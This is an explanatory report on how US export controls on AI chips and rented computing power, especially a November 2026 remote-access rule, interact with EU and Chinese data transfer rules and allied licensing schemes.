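# Fragmentation and interoperability of national rules on AI computing power and cross-border data

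## What is regulated, by whom, and what fragmentation means

Artificial intelligence (AI) services depend on computing power and data, and governments regulate both when they cross borders. Export controls require government permission, called a licence, before listed items, software or technology can go to certain places, users or uses. These controls determine who may buy the most powerful AI chips. Data transfer rules set conditions on sending personal or sensitive data abroad, or on letting someone abroad view it. Different ministries developed the two sets of rules for different reasons, but a company that offers one AI product in several countries often has to satisfy both.

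### Chips, data centres and rented computing power

The most important chip is the AI accelerator, a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work in a modern AI model. Operators install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast links between chips. The resulting capacity is called computing power, or "compute". US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly its operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

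*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, a seller can withhold a physical object much more easily than data or software, regulators can count chips and measure their speed, and very few firms design advanced chips or make the machines that produce them. The paper also warns that this advantage erodes as better chips and algorithms lower the computing power that any given ability requires.

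Many AI companies never own the chips they use. They rent them from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Alibaba, send work over a network and get results back. Lawyers call this remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that US officials advised for years that a provider of computing capacity was exporting nothing, because no hardware was transferred, and that a US rule of November 2026 made a large exception to this position. The older position had effects in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose among the top importers of AI chips, while companies from China, which could not lawfully buy the best chips, appeared free to rent time on them there, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

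Those chips do their work in two stages. In training, developers run very large amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well, which can occupy tens of thousands of linked chips. In the second stage, called inference, the finished model answers requests. Heim and colleagues point out that a training cluster typically reads data stored on site, while a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic. The difference also matters for data law, because training may need one bulk transfer to the cluster's location, whereas running a model for users in another country can send someone's data across the border with every request.

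Few countries have enough chips both to train and to run leading AI models. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that two countries control about ninety per cent of frontier computing power. They conclude that most other states can hope to govern how models run but cannot expect to train leading ones. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly deploy it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. People in the Compute Desert can use large models only by sending their data to machines in other countries, so chip rules and data rules affect them at the same time.

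### One service, four places

Renting computing power lets customers use chips in another country, so a single service can involve four places: where the chip is, where its operator is based, where the user is and where the data came from. Suppose a consultancy in Brazil uses a model to sort a French retailer's customer records, and the model runs in a Malaysian data centre operated by an American cloud company. Malaysia has authority over the building, the United States over the operator and Brazil over the consultancy. EU law sets conditions on transferring the French records out of the Union. Because the chips contain American technology, US export controls can also apply to them, even after they are sold.

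US export controls on advanced chips also depend on who owns the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, requires a US licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates it to November 2023.

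International law recognises several grounds on which a state can claim jurisdiction. Under the territorial principle, a state governs what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it also governs its citizens and companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often the nationality principle gives a foreign government a claim on a data centre. It covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, and records who operated each one. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment value, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which made up 5% of the value.

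The estimate is rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, information on China is limited, and the team found no operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Excluding those projects raises the American share by value to about three quarters.

A government that builds data centres at home to gain digital sovereignty may therefore get less of it than it expects. *Sovereign AI* (2025) separates data localisation, which keeps data inside the country, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology that stores and processes it. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) likewise distinguishes jurisdiction over data from control over hosting and the physical machines. A foreign government with a legal claim over a data centre also has limited power. Richardson and colleagues stress that such a claim gives control only where the state can enforce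 it or the company cooperates.

### Who decides, and what they say they protect

BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The policy statement in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* first directs officials to keep exports from adding to the military potential of countries that threaten the United States, and to preserve American military superiority. It also states industrial aims, including a stronger defence industrial base and continued leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing. It directs officials to consider the economic cost of controls, and states that controls work best when several countries adopt them. BIS described its chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 more narrowly, as limits on China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage.

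The Commerce Department does not always write the rules it announces. BIS (2026) said the November rule on remote access was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale read that wording as a sign of a split inside the government.

The European Union's data rules start from individual rights. Article 1, in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, commits the law to protecting fundamental rights and forbids member states from using data protection as grounds to block the movement of personal data within the Union. Article 44 of the same law, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), permits transfers out of the Union only on set conditions. The regulation rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees respect for privacy and the protection of personal data, according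 to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026).

The European Commission decides whether a foreign country protects data well enough to receive it freely, a finding known as an adequacy decision. Before adopting one, it gets an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection regulators, and needs approval from member states' representatives (European Commission, *Adequacy decisions*). Judges can overturn these decisions, and they struck down EU–US arrangements in 2015 and 2020 (Scott, 2026, *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*). The EU's General Court upheld the third arrangement in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and an appeal is pending.

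China splits the work between two bodies. One of them, the Ministry of Commerce, oversees which goods and technologies count as dual-use (useful for both civilian and military purposes) and who abroad may receive them. CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) lists the aims as national security, national interests and international obligations such as non-proliferation. The regulation also calls for officials to plan for economic development and security together, a pairing already in China Daily's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020).

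The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews outbound transfers of data. DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022) lists the aims of the measures as protecting personal information rights, national security and the public interest, and promoting the "secure and free" movement of data. The measures cover personal information and "important data", meaning data whose leak, alteration or misuse may harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health. *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (Hao, 2024) lists similar aims for the regulator's later provisions. In April 2025, the regulator said that data outside these two categories may leave China freely, according to Global Times.

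Official purposes are the ones a government is ready to defend in public, and they are rarely its only motives. Still, they differ from law to law. The official purposes of American and Chinese export control laws include both economic strength and security, while those of EU data law include both individual rights and a single European market.

### Fragmentation and its opposites

Fragmentation means that the same activity has to meet separate or contradictory rules in each jurisdiction. A kettle maker that sells in Britain, France and the United States faces separate rules, and has to fit three different plugs. Contradictory rules are worse, because if one government orders a company to hand over a file and another forbids it, the company cannot obey both, however much it spends.

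The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* identifies three costs to traders when rules differ between countries: finding out which rules apply, adapting the product and proving conformity to each authority. It accepts that local conditions or preferences justify some differences, but attributes others to regulators working in isolation. For AI, *Position* (2026) argues that these costs act as a trade barrier and fall hardest on small and medium-sized firms.

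States can remedy fragmentation in several ways. Under harmonisation, they adopt identical rules. Since the end of 2024, for example, an EU rule has required the same charging port on new phones in every member state, so a manufacturer needs only one design. Under mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's different rules as equivalent. For example, a tourist can drive a rental car abroad on a home licence because the host country accepts a test it did not set. The OECD's *International regulatory co-operation* also lists equivalence agreements. An adequacy decision is similar to these arrangements but one-way, because the European Commission judges the other country's law and that country does not have to make a finding in return.

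Interoperability means procedures that let one act of compliance count under several rules. The kettle maker might send one laboratory report to three safety regulators, each of which still applies its own limits. Under a similar OECD arrangement on chemical testing, governments accept the same test data, which the OECD estimates helps save more than €309 million a year.

Usage of the term "interoperability" varies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, and treats harmonisation as effectively the same. This broad definition obscures a political difference. Harmonisation requires a state to give up its own legal text. Mutual recognition lets it keep the text but requires it to trust a foreign standard, while interoperability can let it keep both the text and the final decision.

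An extraterritorial rule applies to conduct or companies outside the country that made it. The United States, for example, taxes its citizens' income even when they live abroad, and its export control statute covers certain activities of US persons "wherever located". *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, from the Canadian government's Trade Commissioner Service, states that Chinese law also covers activities outside China that affect the country's security or interests.

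### Aims, text and enforcement

Rules can diverge in what governments want, in what the text requires and in how officials apply it, and rules that are similar in one of these respects can still differ in another. Chinese export control law now resembles American law in using control lists, lists of restricted foreign parties and extraterritorial claims. China's State Council has written of drawing on international practice. But the two governments have opposing security aims. Similar wording therefore makes conflict more likely, because each state can give orders to the same company in a third country.

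Written rules can also differ from the rules an agency enforces. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, in January 2025. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but removed most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). During those eighteen months, a comparison of written rules would have included requirements that BIS had said it would not enforce.

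Governments can also adjust controls in subtler ways. The US suspended for one year its "affiliates rule", which extends restrictions on listed companies to firms they own (Federal Register, 2025). In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS kept the licence requirement for certain chips but changed how it judges applications, and so their likely outcome.

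The EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which lets certified American companies receive personal data from the EU, has been in force since 2023 and had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026. The framework refers to the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, so the European Data Protection Board asked for a review after the US Supreme Court upheld the President's removal of a commissioner. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials on both sides expect no practical effect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may also change. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks up the amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

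### Chronology

| Date | Field | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Data | EU court strikes down the first EU–US data arrangement | Scott |
| April 2016 | Data | EU adopts the GDPR | *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* |
| January 2019 | Data | EU adequacy decision for Japan | European Commission |
| 2020 | Data | EU court strikes down the second EU–US arrangement | Scott |
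| October 2020 | Export control | China adopts its Export Control Law | China Daily |
| June and December 2021 | Data | EU adequacy decisions for the United Kingdom and South Korea | European Commission |
| September 2022 | Data | China's outbound transfer assessments begin | DigiChina |
| October 2022 | Export control | US controls on advanced chips for China | BIS |
| July 2023 | Data | EU adequacy decision for the Data Privacy Framework | European Commission |
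| October 2023 | Export control | US reinforces its chip controls | BIS |
| March 2024 | Data | China issues new cross-border data provisions | Hao |
| December 2024 | Export control | China's dual-use regulation takes effect | CSET |
| January and May 2025 | Export control | US issues the AI Diffusion Rule, then declines to enforce it | Morrison Foerster |
| September 2025 | Data | EU General Court upholds the Data Privacy Framework | Wery |
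| September and November 2025 | Export control | US issues, then suspends, its affiliates rule | Federal Register |
| November 2025 | Data | Commission proposes amendments to the GDPR | Osborne Clarke |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Data | EU renews UK adequacy and adds Brazil | European Commission |
| January 2026 | Export control | US revises licence review for certain chips | BIS |
| June 2026 | Export control | US requires licences for foreign access to two AI models | Woodward and Rogoyski |
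| November 2026 | Export control | US remote-access rule takes effect | Morrison Foerster |

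## How US export controls reach chips and rented computing power

Before shipping an AI chip abroad, a company must check whether the chip is on the US control list, which country it is going to, where the buyer's ultimate parent is based and what the buyer will do with it. If the chip is on the list, the destination, the parent or the use can on its own make a licence necessary. The company then applies to BIS, whose published review policy gives some indication of whether it will grant the licence.

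These questions used to be mainly about the shipment. A rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026, effective the same day, extends them to what happens after delivery, including who rents the chip's computing power over a network.

### Which chips are on the list

BIS gives each type of controlled item a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them have the code 4A090. A chip qualifies mainly through its TPP, for which National Law Review gives the formula in words. In symbols:

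TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

The factor of two is there because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. Manufacturers usually count both when they advertise a chip's speed, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, performs up to 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The chip runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS does not count that higher speed.

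The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the main limits in October 2023 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip falls into the strictest category if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19, so it meets both tests.

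The density test exists because customers can link many small chips together. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958 and fall below the 4,800 limit, but a buyer could link the four and recover most of the original computing power. Each chip would still have a density of about 19, so it would stay on the list.

### Chips made outside the United States

Under the *de minimis* rule, US export controls usually apply to a foreign-made product only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. The threshold is 10% for a few destinations, such as Iran.

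The foreign direct product rule applies based on how a product was made, regardless of its share of American parts. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the rule can cover goods with no American content if they are the "direct product" of US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is American. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* adds that the goods need never pass through the United States. If a Korean company designed a chip with American software and a Taiwanese factory made it on American machines, the chip would need a US licence wherever an American-designed one would. Few factories can make advanced chips without such software or machines, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips.

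BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced chips when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. A foreign-made chip covered by the rule also stays under US control inside a foreign-made server, as National Law Review (2026) notes. A server maker therefore cannot remove the chip from US control by adding European or Asian parts.

The same reasoning lets BIS regulate chips that Chinese firms design and foreign contract factories, called foundries, make. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule removes two ways of showing this when the designer or its ultimate parent is based in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. The designer then generally needs "approved" or "authorized" status from BIS. The change also affects some friendly countries.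 Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### Destination and headquarters

BIS sorts countries into groups. Sending listed AI chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 requires a licence. These groups roughly correspond to concerns about national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. Group D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran. For export controls, the United States counts Hong Kong as part of China and lists Macau separately.

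Under the headquarters test in section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations, a seller needs a licence even for chips going to a friendly country if they are for a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, or one whose ultimate parent is based there (a "restricted company" from here on). For example, if a Shenzhen firm's subsidiary in Singapore orders H100s for a data centre in Japan, the seller needs a licence, although neither Singapore nor Japan is in group D:5. Without the test, a restricted company could get around a ban by registering a subsidiary abroad.

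When BIS restated the test in May 2026, Beijing criticised the move. Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, because overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms already could not buy the chips freely.

The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for five more destinations, whatever the use: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau says they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but the rule's summary names only those five.

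American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement. If the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States, the supplier can ship without a licence and send BIS a monthly report instead. According to National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. The headquarters test therefore also favours American companies. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian or German competitor there has to apply for the same chips.

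The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system.

### How BIS judges an application

Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. In 2024 it applied a presumption of denial under section 744.23 to restricted companies and a presumption of approval to most buyers based in the United States or certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024). Sellers could therefore predict most decisions from where the buyer was headquartered.

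Case-by-case review, which carries no presumption either way, has since become more common. In January 2026 BIS moved some sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It will use the same standard for the five countries, and says it will consider US national security and foreign policy, the quality of each country's own export controls, and how well that country cooperates on enforcement. Officials can therefore treat two similar buyers differently, which makes the outcome harder to predict for a company planning a data centre.

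### The remote-access rule

Some licence requirements depend on how the buyer will use an item, even if the destination and the buyer would otherwise be acceptable. The November rule adds one such requirement in a new section 744.24. BIS argues that a company can use computing power to train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation whether it owns the chips or rents them. One law firm's analysis, The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), concludes that BIS now treats remote access as a form of diversion, comparable to shipping the chips to China.

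Section 744.24 requires a licence when a supplier knows that listed chips or servers are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the chips involved. The requirement applies to data centres in every foreign country, including close allies. The usual licence exceptions do not apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

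National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. The text of the rule therefore does not cover a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Virginia.

#### The threshold in chips

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives just under 758, so 758 H100s exceed the limit. They would fill 95 standard servers of eight chips each. Newer chips reach it sooner, as National Law Review's estimates show:

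| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. The new limit is also small next to the tens of thousands of chips that can go into training a leading model. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take about thirteen months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more operations than that poses systemic risk. A developer below the threshold can still adapt existing models or serve a modest number of users, but it cannot train a large model quickly.

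TPP measures speed, so the rule limits how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long it can use them. On its face, the rule would allow a Chinese company to rent 700 H100s for three years but require a licence to rent 800 for a week.

Law firms' summaries differ on whether the limit applies to each restricted company separately or to all of a data centre's restricted customers combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power provided to a single restricted company, while Holland & Knight refers to power provided to restricted "companies". A data centre that rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms would be below a per-company limit but well above a combined one.

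#### Linked sites and indirect access

A data centre operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings, because the rule counts the total capacity of "linked data centers". These are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. The link between them can be an ordinary digital connection. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to restricted companies from the rest.

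The rule also covers computing power that reaches a restricted company through someone else. According to Holland & Knight, a supplier needs a licence if it has reason to know that the data centre's unrestricted customer is training or helping to train models for a restricted company, or providing models to one. The last condition is very broad, because many software firms sell access to AI models to customers around the world, some of them Chinese.

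#### Customer checks

A supplier is responsible only for what it knows, but "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The rule makes it hard for sellers of chips and servers to claim ignorance, because they must obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. Those checks must establish whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS included control as well as ownership so that companies could not avoid the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

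If a data centre cannot or will not answer, the seller has to resolve the matter before shipping. Otherwise BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. This gives chip suppliers a reason to press data centres for information that BIS might struggle to obtain abroad. A data centre in Norway, for example, may therefore have to tell an American supplier who its customers are.

#### Changes of use after delivery

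A data centre may have no restricted customers when its chips arrive, then sign one a year later. BIS treats this as a "transfer (in-country)", the regulations' term for a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country. The data centre's owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips and they never move. Suppliers who ship without a licence have to warn recipients of this requirement, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

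The licence requirement for renting out chips also applies to American operators. A US cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent a restricted company chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million.

Data centres that provided this much computing power before 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 in guidance of 1 December, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, so whether they meet the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS works. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

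#### The exclusion for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use large numbers of AI chips to decide which products or posts to show each user. BIS says that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security, and it requires a report rather than a licence when a restricted company uses the computing power only for such systems. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and it cannot include a model that generates new content.

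The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion narrow. The same chips can rank videos and train a chatbot, but a company that wants to rely on the exclusion has to give up switching them between such uses.

### Three customers

Three invented customers show how the parts of section 744.24 combine. In each case, a data centre operator outside the United States wants to buy more H100s, and its supplier has asked about the operator's existing customers.

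A developer based in Hangzhou rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand through its Singapore subsidiary, and runs them as one system. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, for a combined 12.7 million. The supplier needs a licence because the combined total exceeds the threshold and the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China. If the two sites were unconnected, neither would exceed the threshold, but shipping the chips to Malaysia and Thailand would still require a licence because of the destination, unless the operator had an American parent.

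A software company in India rents 2,000 H100s in a German data centre, with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 31.7 million. The company has no owners in a restricted country and uses the chips for its own products, so section 744.24 requires no licence at any volume. It then signs a contract to train a model for a bank in Beijing. If it uses more than 757 of the chips for that work, the data centre is indirectly providing the bank, a restricted company, with more computing power than permitted. The data centre's operator will learn of this only if it asks the company who its clients are.

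An online retailer based in Hong Kong rents 1,000 H100s in Spain, which total about 15.8 million TPP, and uses them only to rank products for shoppers. That total exceeds the threshold, but the recommender exclusion applies once BIS receives the report. If the retailer later uses the same chips to also run a model that writes product descriptions, it loses the exclusion and the operator needs a licence.

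### The dispute over BIS's authority

The November rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the agency restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

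WilmerHale sees the bill as a problem for the November rule, because if BIS needed a new statute to regulate remote access, it is unclear how it can now do so under the old one. BIS describes the rule as a logical extension of existing controls, since a restricted company already needed a licence to obtain the chips themselves. The strength of that argument depends on which chips are involved.

For new shipments, BIS has a strong case because the licence applies to the export of a physical chip, and US regulations have long made exports depend on what the buyer will do with the item. The supplier can decline to sell, and BIS does not have to regulate the rental service.

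BIS's authority over chips already abroad is harder to establish. BIS can point to the definition of a transfer within a country, which includes a change of use even if the item does not move. But WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide abroad, and that the rule does not identify which legal prohibition would require existing data centres to get a licence. Data centres may comply even if BIS's legal case is weak, because those that defy the deadline risk losing their supply of American chips, and few operators could stay competitive without them.

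The most doubtful part of the rule is BIS's claim, in the introduction, that the headquarters test it added to section 744.23 in 2023 already covered some remote access. The test concerns chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says these words always included cases in which a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the 2023 rule under this reading to report themselves.

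This older control has no 12 million threshold, so it could cover a small data centre with 200 H100s if a Chinese company used 101 of them. A very large data centre could rent thousands to the same company without reaching half, and so fall outside the control. The new section closes this gap for the future, but the small data centre's operator may have been unknowingly breaking the law for three years.

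Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review describes the new reading as retroactive. The 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing power. If BIS tried to punish a company for earlier rentals, the company could argue that it had relied on the agency's published advice and had no fair notice of any other reading.

Courts may take a long time to settle these questions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so companies must rely on narrower arguments, such as that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The rule could also change before then. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which applies immediately but is open to public comment until 19 January 2027.

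### Early effects on Chinese developers

The rule was about two weeks old in early December 2026, and existing rentals could continue until February. Most of the evidence is therefore forecasts by companies, analysts and unnamed insiders.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba said that it might have to change some plans for data centres abroad. These statements carry some weight because listed companies have little reason to exaggerate bad news to their investors.

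Moonshot, a Beijing developer that rents most of its training capacity and prefers overseas providers, is especially exposed. If it loses all overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to a person with knowledge of its operations cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The person also said that capacity within China could not make up the difference. The loss of access may be only partial, since BIS may grant some licences.

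The delay at another Chinese developer, Z.AI (also called Zhipu), is weaker evidence. The company had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The source added that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation affect developers sooner, because they use other models' answers mainly to refine a model they have already trained. Limits on remote access matter more for the long initial training runs behind a flagship model, so their main effect should appear later.

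Lenders have reacted sooner. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, in Hindustan Times, reports that bankers are reconsidering plans to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that intended to provide computing power to ByteDance. Projects like this can stall before BIS refuses any licence, because a bank must consider whether the borrower will still have a customer. China's Commerce Ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls.

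Chinese developers are also looking for alternatives. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent capacity in Europe, although section 744.24 applies there too. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that some firms are exploring access to American and European data centres through local companies with no obvious Chinese ties. The ownership checks in Europe target this arrangement. The insiders also doubted that such companies could find clusters large enough to train new models.

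Chinese chips are the main long-term substitute. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, people familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times. Huawei plans two new AI chips for 2027, but their published specifications trail those of Nvidia's best. The effect of the export controls will differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than developers that combine Nvidia and domestic hardware. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

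## How licensing arrangements between allies are designed

The United States wants its allies to buy American AI chips and wants to keep the chips' computing power away from China's military. Officials designing an access-sharing arrangement have to decide whether to trust a whole country, a company or a single data centre, and whether to cap the computing power it can receive. They also decide what the recipient must promise and prove, and who can withdraw access.

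Approving a whole country is the easiest arrangement to run, since exporters only have to check the destination, but it covers careless companies along with careful ones. If regulators instead approve each company on its own record, they know whom to hold responsible. They can also approve a single data centre, which an inspector can visit, but the company then has to apply again for the next one.

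### Shared lists and equivalent controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 member states, including the United States, Japan, India and nearly all of the EU. Members keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods that each promises to control, and they exchange information about some of their exports and refusals. The arrangement sets no caps, and each member makes its own licensing decisions. Membership gives no right to buy anything, so the United States can block the sale of a listed machine to a fellow member.

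Any change to the Wassenaar list requires consensus, so one member can block it. Russia, a member, has held up many additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and groups of other members have adopted the same controls separately under national law. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology and chipmaking equipment to the EU's own list after Wassenaar's members had failed to agree on them. The United States set its TPP thresholds for AI chips alone, outside Wassenaar, and companies in allied countries observe them mainly because American law covers the chips.

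In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, which lets exporters send certain goods without a licence to countries that control the same goods in a similar way. The partner country keeps its own law and BIS judges whether that law is good enough, much as the European Commission judges another country's data protection law in an adequacy decision. The exception covers quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and a few other technologies, but not AI chips.

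### The AI Diffusion Rule

For AI chips, BIS tried to combine caps with trust in countries and companies in one worldwide scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule's stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to destinations and companies that accepted security conditions.

The rule required a licence for advanced chips to every destination and then exempted 18 partners (Mondaq, 2025): ten EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The other 17 EU members, including Poland and Portugal, did not qualify. For them and most of the rest of the world, BIS would presume approval up to a cap for each country. The standard cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and a government could double it by signing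 a security agreement with Washington. BIS would presume denial for arms-embargoed countries such as China.

A company could get around its country's cap by becoming a validated end user, a customer that BIS vets in advance so that suppliers need no licence for each shipment. BIS had used this status since 2007 and opened it to data centres in 2024. The Diffusion Rule split it in two:

- Universal status was for companies from the United States and the partner countries. One authorisation let them build data centres almost anywhere outside arms-embargoed countries. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could place no more than 7% in any single other country.
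- National status was open to companies from any country not under an arms embargo. It covered specified locations up to a specified scale, which the White House put at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

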